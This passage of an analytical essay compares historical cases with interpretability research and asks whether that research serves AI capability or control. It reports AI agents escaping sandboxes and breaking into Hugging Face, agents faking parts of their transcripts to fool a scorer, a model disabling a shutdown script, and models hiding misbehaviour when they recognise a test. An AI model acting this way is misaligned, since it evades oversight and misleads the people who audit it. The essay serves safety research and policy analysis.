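| Attention heads | Transformer, then explanation, then H3 and Mamba | Mostly, perhaps a year later | No clear control gain to judge by | Companies that pay for computing power | 9 months to H3; no clear control use in nearly 5 years |
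| Reading internal states | Models, then tools | Much of it, through better questioning | It needed access more than explanation | AI companies; outside assessors with permission | About 10 years for probes, under a year for NLAs |
| Training on internal states | Models, then methods | Yes, later or at higher cost | It needed access and some understanding | Developers | About 8 years to the first probe-based penalties |

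Since the selection is deliberately mixed, the reasons behind the outcomes are more informative than a count of the rows.

### What the cases share and where they part

People controlled boilers, thalidomide and the first cloned genes mostly with tests, sealed rooms and restrictions on use. They needed to understand the mechanism when no practical test could reveal the danger. A chip designer cannot wait twenty years to see whether a line on the chip breaks, an inspector cannot see every crack, and an evaluator learns little from a model's good behaviour if the model has recognised the test without saying so. In all three situations, a rough account of the mechanism was useful as long as somebody checked it against measurements.

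Improving a technology and making it safer often depended on different explanations. Band theory led to the junction transistor, while engineers used the physics of moving metal atoms to predict when a chip would fail. Carnot's theory showed how much work an engine could get from coal, but boilers became safer through knowledge of iron and water levels. Biologists used restriction enzymes to cut DNA, and made their bacterium safer by disabling its cell wall to weaken it. Roughly, builders used knowledge of how a thing works, while inspectors used knowledge of how it fails. Metal fatigue fits this pattern because it is purely a way of failing, and control gained more from understanding it than in any other historical case. Thalidomide fits less well because cereblon is involved in both the drug's benefit and its harm, and chemists have so far used the discovery of its role mainly to make new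 drugs.

The AI cases look similar so far. Engineers were the first to use the finding about induction heads, which explain how a model does something useful. A model's hidden suspicion that it is being tested explains how an evaluation goes wrong, and auditors used that finding first. But it is harder to separate how a neural network works from how it fails than it is with a boiler. A crack plays no part in making steam, while a model that deceives its users relies on many of the same abilities as one that helps them.

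Knowledge also improved control only where somebody had the power to act on it, as salaried steamboat inspectors, aviation regulators, the FDA and NIH did. The four assessors work inside OpenAI with the company's permission, and the company decides what to do about most of their findings.

The cases differ most clearly in how much the builders needed an explanation. Gene cloning and the junction transistor depended heavily on one. Watt and the Cornish engineers managed without a theory of heat, and today's hybrid language models would probably exist without the work on induction heads. The difference seems to be whether small adjustments could have produced the same result. A Cornish engineer could close a valve slightly earlier and see the effect in the coal bill. It is hard to think of anything a biologist in 1965 could have adjusted, step by step, until they could cut DNA at a chosen point.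 AI developers are closer to the Cornish engineers, because they can change a design, train it and check its score.

### Project Hindsight

Several research groups have tried to replace hand-picked stories about science and invention with systematic counts. The US Defense Department made the first large attempt in the 1960s, to find out what it was getting for its research money. Its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project Hindsight*, in 1969.

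Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including two Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope. They compared each with the older equipment it replaced and traced the origins of any knowledge that the older design had not used. They counted each new idea, together with the first work to show that it was feasible, as one "event". They documented 710 events and estimated that a more thorough search would have found two or three times as many.

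Most of the events came from people working on a known military problem. In 61%, the work was meant to meet a specific system's requirements. More than 85% of the technology events happened after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem. Only a handful of events came from basic science. Much of the knowledge did not exist when engineers started to develop the weapon. For the Lance missile, 41% of the events came after that point, and for Minuteman II, 60% did.

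The department had directly paid for more than 85% of the new knowledge its weapons used, although it accounted for only about 60% of the relevant spending by government and industry. It had an interest in this result because it was defending its research budget. But we would also expect the result if research is most useful to the people who commission it, and the eight cases fit that explanation.

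Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, warned readers not to draw conclusions about the total value of science. His teams had about three months for each system, looked only at work done after the Second World War, and left out research that nobody had used. He thought it unlikely that people who knew nothing of quantum mechanics could have invented the transistor, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier.

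Critics later objected that the count gave major and minor events equal weight. The transistor, for example, was one of the few events from basic science, and it counted the same as a minor improvement to a single component. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering did note that many of the systems relied on transistor technology, along with information theory, inertial guidance and rocket propulsion. Most of the research in these four areas was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew what problems design engineers were struggling with. Basic and applied research therefore seem less sharply divided than the totals suggest.

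### TRACES

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned a reply to the project's early results. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES, followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

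The researchers sorted events into non-mission research (done for the sake of knowledge), mission-oriented research (done with an application in mind), and development. Some of the histories they traced went back to the 1850s. The one for ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ended with the first commercial use in the early 1950s. About 70% of the events were non-mission research, which was most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation.

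The usual explanation for the disagreement is that Hindsight looked back only about twenty years and so missed the older science. The timing of the TRACES events makes it possible to check how much this matters:

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events already complete | Mission-oriented events already complete |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

In a simplified example, 70 of 100 events are non-mission and the other 30 are all mission-oriented. A study that looked back only twenty years would miss 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones. It would find 21 non-mission events and about 19 others, so the non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%. If the other 30 were instead all development work from the last few years, the study would find every one of them and the share would fall to 41%.

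A twenty-year limit would therefore have reduced the share to about half, which is still far more than Hindsight found, so most of the disagreement must have other causes. The biggest cause is probably the choice of what to trace. The Hindsight teams asked what made a new missile better than the last one, so they didn't count anything that both missiles used. The TRACES researchers asked where a new kind of device had come from, and they stopped at its first appearance, before engineers began refining it. The two studies also sorted events differently. Hindsight had detailed definitions, while each TRACES team used its own judgement, and a team could reasonably file the same experiment under either heading.

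Each sponsor got an answer that supported its own budget. In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the NSF of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit the Defense Department's results. Five hand-picked inventions are a weak basis for a general claim. But the two findings do not contradict each other, because older science can be essential to the first version of a technology and add little to later versions.

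For AI, the Hindsight question is what makes next year's language model better than this year's, and the TRACES question is what will eventually replace the transformer. Interpretability could contribute little to next year's model and still contribute a good deal to the transformer's replacement.

### Comroe and Dripps

In medicine, the best-known count is the one Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anaesthetist, published in 1976. They were answering politicians who wanted less basic research and more effort to apply existing knowledge. They asked scientists which advances had been important. Of the articles judged essential to later advances in treating the heart and lungs, 41% had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% reported basic research.

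In *From bedside to bench* (2010), Grant, Green and Mason tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies and concluded that the original method was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then asked experts to choose five advances and followed the citations back from them. By this measure, only 2 to 21% of the underlying research was basic, and it took about 17 years to have an effect. They caution against reading too much into these figures. Their study covered a different branch of medicine and classified research differently, so the share for heart and lung medicine could be well above 21%.

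*Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, a paper by critics of animal experiments, collects further objections to Comroe and Dripps's count. By some estimates, about half the people they surveyed were basic researchers themselves. In 1987 Richard Smith of the *British Medical Journal* pointed out that the list of advances, meant to show the value of science for health, left out the discovery that smoking causes heart and lung disease. He considered this the most useful finding for most doctors treating those diseases. It was also one of the greatest successes of black-box evidence, since researchers had established it largely by comparing the health of smokers and non-smokers, without needing to know how smoke damages a cell.

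### Looking forward instead of back

All these studies start from a success and look back, so they show where successes came from but not how often research leads to one. Measuring that requires starting with the research. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* cites a count that did so, using 101 highly promising basic papers published between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, 27 of them had led to randomised trials and five to a licensed treatment. Most key articles behind a treatment could therefore be basic research even if only one promising basic paper in twenty leads to a treatment.

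Following citations forward can also make research look more useful than it was. In *Tracing Long-Term Outcomes of Basic Research Using Citation Networks*, Onken, Miklos and Aragon (2020) began with 18,197 papers from the early 1980s that acknowledged money from one American institute for basic biology. They added the papers that cited these, and then the papers that cited those, for a total of more than 9 million. Patents that cited at least one of these papers protected 72% of the approved drug products for which the researchers had patent information. But citations connect so much research after two or three steps that this figure doesn't show the institute was responsible for 72% of new drugs. The same caution applies to the line of influence from induction heads through H3 and Mamba to the hybrid models of 2026.

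Each of the eight cases was also traced back from a known result, so together they show more about how explanations get used than about how often. A low count for basic research does not mean that engineers worked without understanding, because "basic research" describes why somebody did the work, not whether it produced an explanation. Black's equation for chip lifetimes, for example, came from a mission-oriented project for the Air Force, but it is based on a mechanism.

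### A count for language models

The closest equivalent for AI is *From Insights to Actions* (2024), in which Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues measured how research on understanding language models had influenced the rest of natural language processing, the field that develops software to handle human language. They collected every paper from the field's two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in total. They used a classifier to pick out "interpretability and analysis" work. In spring 2024 they also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

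Most citations of interpretability research come from outside the subfield, and papers on efficiency and on large language models cite it more often than papers on most other topics. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 outside papers that had drawn heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and found that over 33% proposed a new method.

Interpretability and analysis work has less influence on the field's most important papers. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, which include widely used models, datasets and training methods, 22 were strongly influenced by some of this work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability and analysis findings probably did not drive the most influential papers, even though those papers often cite them.

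Twenty-two out of 50 is a sizeable share, but the measure is generous. The search engine Semantic Scholar automatically labels which influences are strong. The category is also much wider than mechanistic understanding, since it includes papers that only test models from outside. About a third of the category's 50 most-cited papers had evaluation as a main contribution. For example, some of the new methods for reducing bias drew on collections of stereotypes used to test models. But the count also misses much mechanistic work, which appears at other conferences or on company websites.

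In the survey, most respondents agreed that the previous five years of progress would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Most of the eight cases support a similar answer to the second question. Respondents who worked on interpretability gave it less credit than outsiders did. They may know its limits better, or they may judge it by its average paper while outsiders remember the best ones. Opinions also varied by topic, with 72% of respondents calling it very important for work on bias and 31% calling it unimportant for engineering large language models, the topic closest to capability.

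The survey shows little about what AI companies do. Doctoral students made up 41% of the respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The survey also came before the NLAs and the large hybrid models of 2025 and 2026.

### The missing count of control gains

None of these studies counted control gains. The Hindsight teams looked for knowledge that made weapons more effective or cheaper, TRACES followed inventions, and Comroe and Dripps followed treatments. Mosbach and colleagues left out effects on users' trust and on regulation. Some of the influence they found concerns control, such as the work on bias, but they did not separate it from the rest.

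The omission biases the record towards capability. Engineers who use a finding to build something often cite it in a paper or patent, but an audit that delays a release may leave no public trace, just as a boiler that did not burst did not appear in the accident lists. Historians could estimate the effect of steamboat inspection only because they had decades of explosions to count and a rough measure of traffic. The closest equivalent for AI is an experiment like AuditBench, which measures how well a tool works but not how often companies use it or act on the result.

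Many papers have used interpretability to improve models, and few have used it to control them. This is weaker evidence than it seems that understanding does more for capability, because the gap might only reflect what people publish.

### More people against fewer methods

One argument for expecting capability to gain more is that it is the easier problem and has more people working on it, so a finding that could serve either purpose would mostly serve capability. A counterargument from the 2023 debate about H3 is that a new method is worth more in a field that has few.

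A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two considerations compare. Suppose each method has a 10% chance of solving a given problem, independently of the others. With *n* methods, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^*n*

Suppose there are 30 methods for a capability problem and 2 for a control problem. Engineers have a 50% chance of turning a new finding into a method, while the smaller group of safety researchers has a 5% chance.

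| | Capability | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with existing methods | 95.8% | 19.0% |
| Chance with one more method | 96.2% | 27.1% |
| Gain from one more method | 0.4 points | 8.1 points |
| Chance that somebody develops the method | 50% | 5% |
| Expected gain | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

Control gains about twice as much as capability here, even though engineers are ten times as likely to use the finding. An extra method is worth 19 times as much for control as for capability, so capability would gain more only if engineers were more than 19 times as likely to develop one.

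The result depends on the assumption that a new method for capability adds less when developers already have many others, as happens when the methods all solve the same problem. This isn't always true. If every method cuts the cost of training by 5%, the thirty-first saves the same proportion as the first. The cases include examples of both. H3's advantage over an older layer nearly vanished once engineers combined each with ordinary attention, which suggests that the methods overlap. Tools that help developers find faulty training data probably add to the gains from other methods. A point of control may also be worth much more or less than a point of capability.

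The reply refutes the claim that more users must mean more benefit for capability. It does not show that control gains more, because nobody knows the actual numbers.

### Findings that help both

A second argument starts from Hobbhahn and Chan's view that the more useful a tool is for safety, the more it can improve models. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed his opinion to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, also expects the two to go together if the field succeeds. By itself this link is neutral, though people sometimes take it as a reason for pessimism.

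In the example from the start, a dangerous system was ten years away and adequate control was twelve. One finding brought control forward by three years and the system by one, which closed the two-year gap. Doubling both effects would bring control to year six and the system to year eight, leaving two years to spare. Another finding brought control forward by three years but the system by four, so the gap grew to three years. Doubling those effects would bring control to year six and the system to year two, a gap of four years. If both kinds of usefulness grow in proportion, better tools enlarge whatever advantage already exists, so the ratio between the two is what matters.

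The historical cases also give reason to doubt that the benefits to capability and control grow in proportion. Thermodynamics became far more useful to engine builders but never did much for boiler safety. The Paris law helped with both, but regulators decided how much of the benefit manufacturers could use to make aircraft lighter. Stephen Casper, another contributor to the same post, points out that many techniques for making networks easier to interpret make them perform worse. Nanda thinks interpretability is still far better on balance than most capability research. That comparison matters when a researcher would otherwise work on capability, but not when the alternative is another kind of safety research.

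The average ratio may also be a poor guide, because a few findings are likely to have most of the effect. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that a researcher who has published five minor results without harm should not conclude that a major one will be harmless too. Their example is a full explanation of superposition, the way networks store more concepts than they have neurons. It could help researchers understand models much better, but it might also lead to designs that need a tenth of the computing power. The past record contains no interpretability finding with that large an effect on either control or capability.

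### Scale, trial and error

A third, more reassuring argument is that explanations should add little to capability, because AI has advanced mostly through larger models, more data and trial and error. Much of the evidence supports this account of past progress, including the 28 leading papers that don't draw heavily on interpretability and the hybrid models, whose developers found the best mixture of layers by training several.

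It is less secure as a prediction. One contributor to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. If engineers found today's designs largely by guesswork, those designs are probably far from the best that the hardware and data allow, and understanding could lead to a large improvement. The steam engine offers some support. Cornish engineers made rapid progress by small adjustments until about 1846, yet their engines still wasted most of the heat. Diesel later did much better with a design that began from theory. Developers have little need for explanations while trial and error keeps working, but they would need them more if it became slower or more expensive.

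The argument also doesn't show that interpretability helps with control. If companies can build powerful models without understanding them, interpretability is unlikely to speed them up much, which is reassuring for people who want to publish it. But it could be equally unhelpful for safety. Casper suspects that much mechanistic research may not matter greatly to engineers working on capability or safety. The case for interpretability needs separate evidence that it finds things other methods miss. Some of the best evidence so far is the discovery of hidden test awareness in Claude models, but AuditBench shows that methods needing fewer resources often do as well.

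### Where the comparison with AI is weak

People still remember the historical explanations because they were mature and successful. Carnot's theory applies to every heat engine, and the Paris law applies to many metal parts. Interpretability has so far produced mostly small findings about particular abilities of particular models. A neural network may contain thousands of mechanisms that no single theory covers, so induction heads are a poor match for thermodynamics. It might be fairer to compare interpretability findings with the hundreds of minor, mostly forgotten events in Project Hindsight.

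Using an explanation of a neural network can also change the network and make the explanation less useful. A model trained against a probe may learn to cheat in ways the probe misses, whereas a fatigue crack does not move to where inspectors have stopped looking. De Havilland accidentally altered a test cabin and could have tested another, but a developer who trains on a detector changes the model that people will use.

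The time it takes to use a finding is another poor guide. A physicist in the 1930s could not tell whether a theory or a dirty crystal was at fault, whereas an interpretability researcher with access to a model can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly. This should shorten the delay for both uses. For control, though, much of the historical delay had little to do with knowledge, and better instruments would not shorten that part. Steamboat inspectors needed a law that paid them, and the limit of validity for ageing airliners came 22 years after the accident that prompted it.

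Boilers, aircraft and drugs became safer largely because earlier ones had killed people and somebody investigated the deaths. That process requires a failure that society notices and survives, and then time to change the rules. Some AI researchers fear failures that would leave no chance to do this. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the five historical cases in which people imposed serious controls before any known harm. They did so when the technique was about a year old, few laboratories could use it, and one agency paid for most of the work. Advanced AI already has many users and several wealthy developers, and no single funder could make them all wait.

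## Research directions that favour control

A researcher has to choose a topic before anyone knows how people will use the results. The eight cases suggest four questions to ask at that point:

1. **Does the research study failure or performance?** Work on how cracks grow mostly helped inspectors, while work on how heat becomes motion mostly helped engine builders.
2. **Does its use require a checker who is independent of the developer?** If so, builders gain little from it by themselves. But it also does little good until such a checker has access and some power. The steamboat law of 1838 had no measurable effect while inspectors lived on fees from the owners.
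3. **Does it work without changing the model?** Reading activations leaves a model's abilities as they were, and the explanation stays valid. Training on activations may change both.
4. **Could a rule refer to its result?** A rule needs a figure or a finding on which two inspectors would agree, such as the test pressure in the 1852 steamboat law.

These are only rules of thumb, and a direction that does badly on them may still be worth pursuing. Applied to six directions in interpretability, they give roughly these answers:

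| Direction | Studies failure? | Needs an independent checker? | Leaves the model unchanged? | Could a rule refer to its result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Investigation of incidents | Yes | Yes, to be credible | Yes | Yes |
| Models' values and motives | Both | Mostly | Yes, if researchers only read them | Not yet |
| What training data teaches | Both | No | No, it shapes the next model | Perhaps |
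| Theory of learning and architecture | Mostly performance | No | No, its main use is in new designs | Hardly |
| Models built to be interpretable | Mostly performance | No | No, it needs a new model | In principle |

### Detection and monitoring

A monitor checks a model for failures without changing it, and a regulator could set limits on the resulting figures, such as the share of harmful conversations the monitor catches. Developers also want monitors themselves, mainly to prevent misuse, so the benefit to control does not depend entirely on outsiders.

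Outsiders may still have to check that the monitor is running. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the company's current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running at the time. In this case, an enforced rule requiring the monitor to run would probably have helped more than a better monitor.

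The main doubt about this direction is how long its methods will keep working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning about written reasoning and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect its monitorability.

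A good monitor can also make it acceptable to release a model that a company would otherwise have held back, much as strict precautions made it acceptable to sell thalidomide again. The monitor still improves control, but it also puts more powerful models into use.

### Investigation of incidents

Investigating why a model did something harmful necessarily means studying a failure, and the answer affects what people should do next. A confused model may need clearer instructions, while one that was deliberately working against its developer may need to be withdrawn.

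Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated an apparent case of a model resisting shutdown. While solving mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda, Smith and colleagues report that they read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and found it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

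The investigators of the July break-in were in a worse position, because they had less reason to trust what the agents wrote. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had expected a scorer to read their transcripts and had researched how to fake, edit or delete them. METR found that they had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better fakes. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry searched METR's 91 pages and OpenAI's 51 for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none.

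He concludes that nobody examined the model's internals, partly because the tools for analysing such a long episode are immature. Better tools will take time, but developers could already keep the model's weights and an accurate record of the text, which would let investigators recompute the activations months later. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The Comet inquiry depended on a piece of cabin roof that a fishing boat had recovered from the sea, and a law could require AI companies to keep the weights and text as equivalent evidence.

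Investigations are limited because they start only after something has gone wrong. Developers also have reason to prefer a flattering explanation, so investigations need someone independent more than monitoring does.

### Models' values and motives

Anyone deciding whether to trust a model with sensitive work wants to know if its reasons for behaving well will still apply when nobody is watching. Behavioural tests can be badly misleading about this. According to Nanda, Smith and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but in roughly 8% after researchers partly suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested.

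A company that can find a model's motives may also learn to adjust them, either to make the model more honest or to make it more persistent and agreeable to customers. This research therefore favours control mainly when the people who examine a model's motives do not also sell the model.

A larger problem for regulation is that nobody can independently check a claim about a model's motives. Auditing games are a partial substitute, because researchers plant the motive and so know the right answer. A regulator could require auditors to find the planted motive in most of a set of such models before accepting their verdict on a real one. Few auditors would qualify now, because most attempts in Anthropic's auditing game failed when the auditors had no access to the training data, even with NLAs.

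### What training data teaches

Goodfire's work on the Dolci dataset showed that researchers can predict some faults before a model has them. Anthropic also wants this ability. Lindsey says his team is needed partly to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

Google DeepMind researchers supervised a related project on training data in which every example contains a misleading cue. In practice, a capable model might notice signs that it is in training and learn to behave well only when it sees them. Nobody can remove such signs completely from the data. After several failed attempts, the project succeeded by removing the patterns for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

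Developers have the most to gain from this direction. A tool that finds the examples that teach flattery can also find the ones that teach programming most efficiently, and developers can use it without any outside checker. It helps control most by making predictions that an auditor can test. Before training a model, a developer could give the auditor a sealed list of what it expects the dataset to teach, and the auditor could later compare the list with the result. If a company's predictions regularly failed, that would show it did not understand its own training.

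### Theory of learning and architecture

Hobbhahn and Chan rank research by how risky it is to publish. They consider foundational insights the riskiest, because these can greatly change how people design or train models. Detection techniques, such as probes, seem safer to them, and they see very little risk in publishing another example of a known kind of finding. Their ranking largely matches the results of the tests above, on which theory does worst.

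There is still a serious case for theory. Lucius, a contributor to their post, thinks that reliably detecting deception may require enough understanding to write by hand a language model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He also expects that much understanding to carry a high risk of large capability gains. If he is right, researchers cannot learn to detect deception reliably without first acquiring knowledge that could make AI much more capable.

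Hobbhahn and Chan raise the more hopeful possibility that a better theory might produce designs that are both more efficient and easier to interpret. They doubt this would last, because engineers would soon modify the designs by trial and error. The hybrid models of 2025 and 2026 give that doubt some support, since the layers that save computing power are also harder to inspect.

### Models built to be interpretable

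Researchers can train a model to be easier to explain than an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting most of a model's weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

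The models learned to write Python, a programming language. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team removed as much of the model as it could without spoiling performance and counted the connections in the circuit that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Across several tasks, performance held up when everything except the circuit was removed, but dropped sharply without the circuit.

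Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list and therefore needs two closing brackets. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the whole text so far. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The explanation of how the model performs the task also showed how it fails, which is a reason not to apply the test about failure and performance too strictly.

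Setting most of a model's weights to zero severely limits its capability. When the total number of weights stays the same, more zeros make the circuits simpler but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both simplicity and prediction, but ordinary chips still have to process most of the zeros. For example, if one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs tables with 10 billion entries. Gao and colleagues call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Inkling, the American model mentioned earlier, has roughly 10,000 times as many weights.

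Later work confirmed that the sparse models are unusually easy to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

The inefficiency of sparse models makes this research unlikely to speed up AI, but it also means that no company will adopt them for its main products. A law that required them would in effect require much weaker AI. They are probably most useful for control as a way to study ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have early results with "bridges", which translate a dense model's activations into those of a sparse model and back, so that researchers can examine the sparse model in place of the dense one.

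### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic chose

When Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues gave two main reasons. First, newer models had started to show behaviour that mattered for safety, such as recognising when they were being tested, so researchers could study it directly. Second, the team was disappointed with progress, including its own, towards full reverse-engineering. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments.

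The team's experience with sparse autoencoders had a lot to do with this. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, which turned out to be a poor guide to what they were good for. It learned more from trying them on practical tasks. For example, it had expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar text better than ordinary probes, but mostly they did not. In the audit of Sonnet 4.5, they did no better than a steering pattern made from one pair of prompts. The team still thinks autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

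It now wants each project to prove itself on a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for one expected in future models. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including ordinary questioning. Those exploring out of curiosity should aim to find out within about two weeks whether there is anything worth pursuing. Full reverse-engineering remains "one bet among several".

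Anthropic's team had pursued the ambitious programme for longer. In December 2026, Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in writing and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. Its reasons were also practical. Written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide, and the public needed an explanation of incidents in which AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

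Both teams have therefore moved towards monitoring and investigation, the two directions that do best on the tests. They chose these directions mainly because they expected them to be useful soon. This makes the agreement more reassuring than if they had started from the same historical comparison.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and helped found the field, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and blames years of failure on a flawed basic assumption.

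Leo Gao disagrees in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a proper debugging tool would show many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI may be very different from today's, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. As evidence of progress, he compares his team's circuits with a well-known one from 2022. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his team needs about half a dozen channels and neurons for a task of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be easy to explain.

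*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that neural networks should be easier to explain than living things, because people built them and can examine them completely, and biologists have not given up on explaining living things. People do have that access, but a system with a trillion visible parts can still be too complicated to understand, as one commenter on Gao's post points out. To be certain of an answer about a model, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in it that might change the answer, and no human can keep that much detail in mind.

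Goodfire's recent work on neurons gives the optimists some new evidence. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post (testingthewaters, 2026), reports Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's error by only 2.9%. The post also explains that this may not be enough for safety, because researchers need explanations that hold for nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns new to the model, and that tell them more than they could learn by reading the prompt.

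Other critics worry about what the practical approach will leave out. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if every method has to beat simply questioning the model as a black box, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they produce understanding. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. A third points out that open-ended curiosity also helped create the dangers of AI.

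The most persuasive argument for continuing to seek a full explanation of how a model works is that partial tools may become unreliable. Once developers optimise against a signal, training can teach models to hide it, and a fuller explanation might be harder to evade. But a full explanation is also the kind most likely to help somebody build a better model. It seems reasonable for some groups to keep trying, as long as they have decided beforehand what to do if they succeed.

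### Who should see the results

Choosing a safe topic is only part of the decision, because researchers also choose whom to tell. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. They list four levels of sharing, in order of increasing reach:

1. a private document for a few trusted people
2. a post on a forum where many readers care about AI safety
3. a public preprint
4. a paper at a major conference

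Most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small group of specialists, and researchers can share findings with them privately. Wider publication brings criticism, new recruits and academic credit, but most of the additional readers want better models. Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution by default because nobody can take back a finding once it is published, though they tell beginners not to worry much about a first project.

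Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2023 that interpretability researchers should keep private any understanding that could significantly advance AI. He suggested a network of people from different organisations who would share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to build stronger models. He accepted that secrecy slows research, and thought it much more urgent to close off work aimed directly at capability.

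In his contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Nanda wants a large, open field that includes academics who are excited about capability. He thinks "do no harm" is too high a standard, and that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse people. He thinks choosing what to research matters more than deciding whether to publish, because a project that would do harm if published was probably the wrong project. He also wants the field to give status for understanding models rather than for raising their scores. Stephen Casper similarly advises against most work that is too risky to publish, and adds that people who do such work should not stand to profit.

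Soares and Nanda disagree less than these summaries suggest. In 2023 Soares guessed that the field was not yet near any dangerous insight and that secrecy would hinder its growth. He expected this to change before interpretability became good enough to make a decisive difference. The two differ mainly on when researchers should start keeping their work private, and whether anybody would notice in time that this point had come. Olsson's paper on induction heads looked like basic science with a safety motive, but engineers were building on it nine months later.

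Secrecy also has a flaw that has become more serious since 2023, because much of the best interpretability research now takes place inside companies that build the leading models. If Anthropic or OpenAI withholds a finding, outside auditors can't use it, but the company's own engineers may still be able to. A private network would favour control only if its members could keep findings from their employers as well as from the public, and few employment contracts would allow that.

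### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists have tried this kind of restraint before. In January 1939 German chemists published evidence that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to withhold any results on this question. Szilard's American colleagues reluctantly agreed to delay their own papers.

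Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, in March and April. Its April paper estimated that each split released three or four neutrons, which was somewhat too high, but the result showed that a chain reaction was plausible. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the possibility of a new explosive. The Americans then released their own results, since they no longer had anything to protect.

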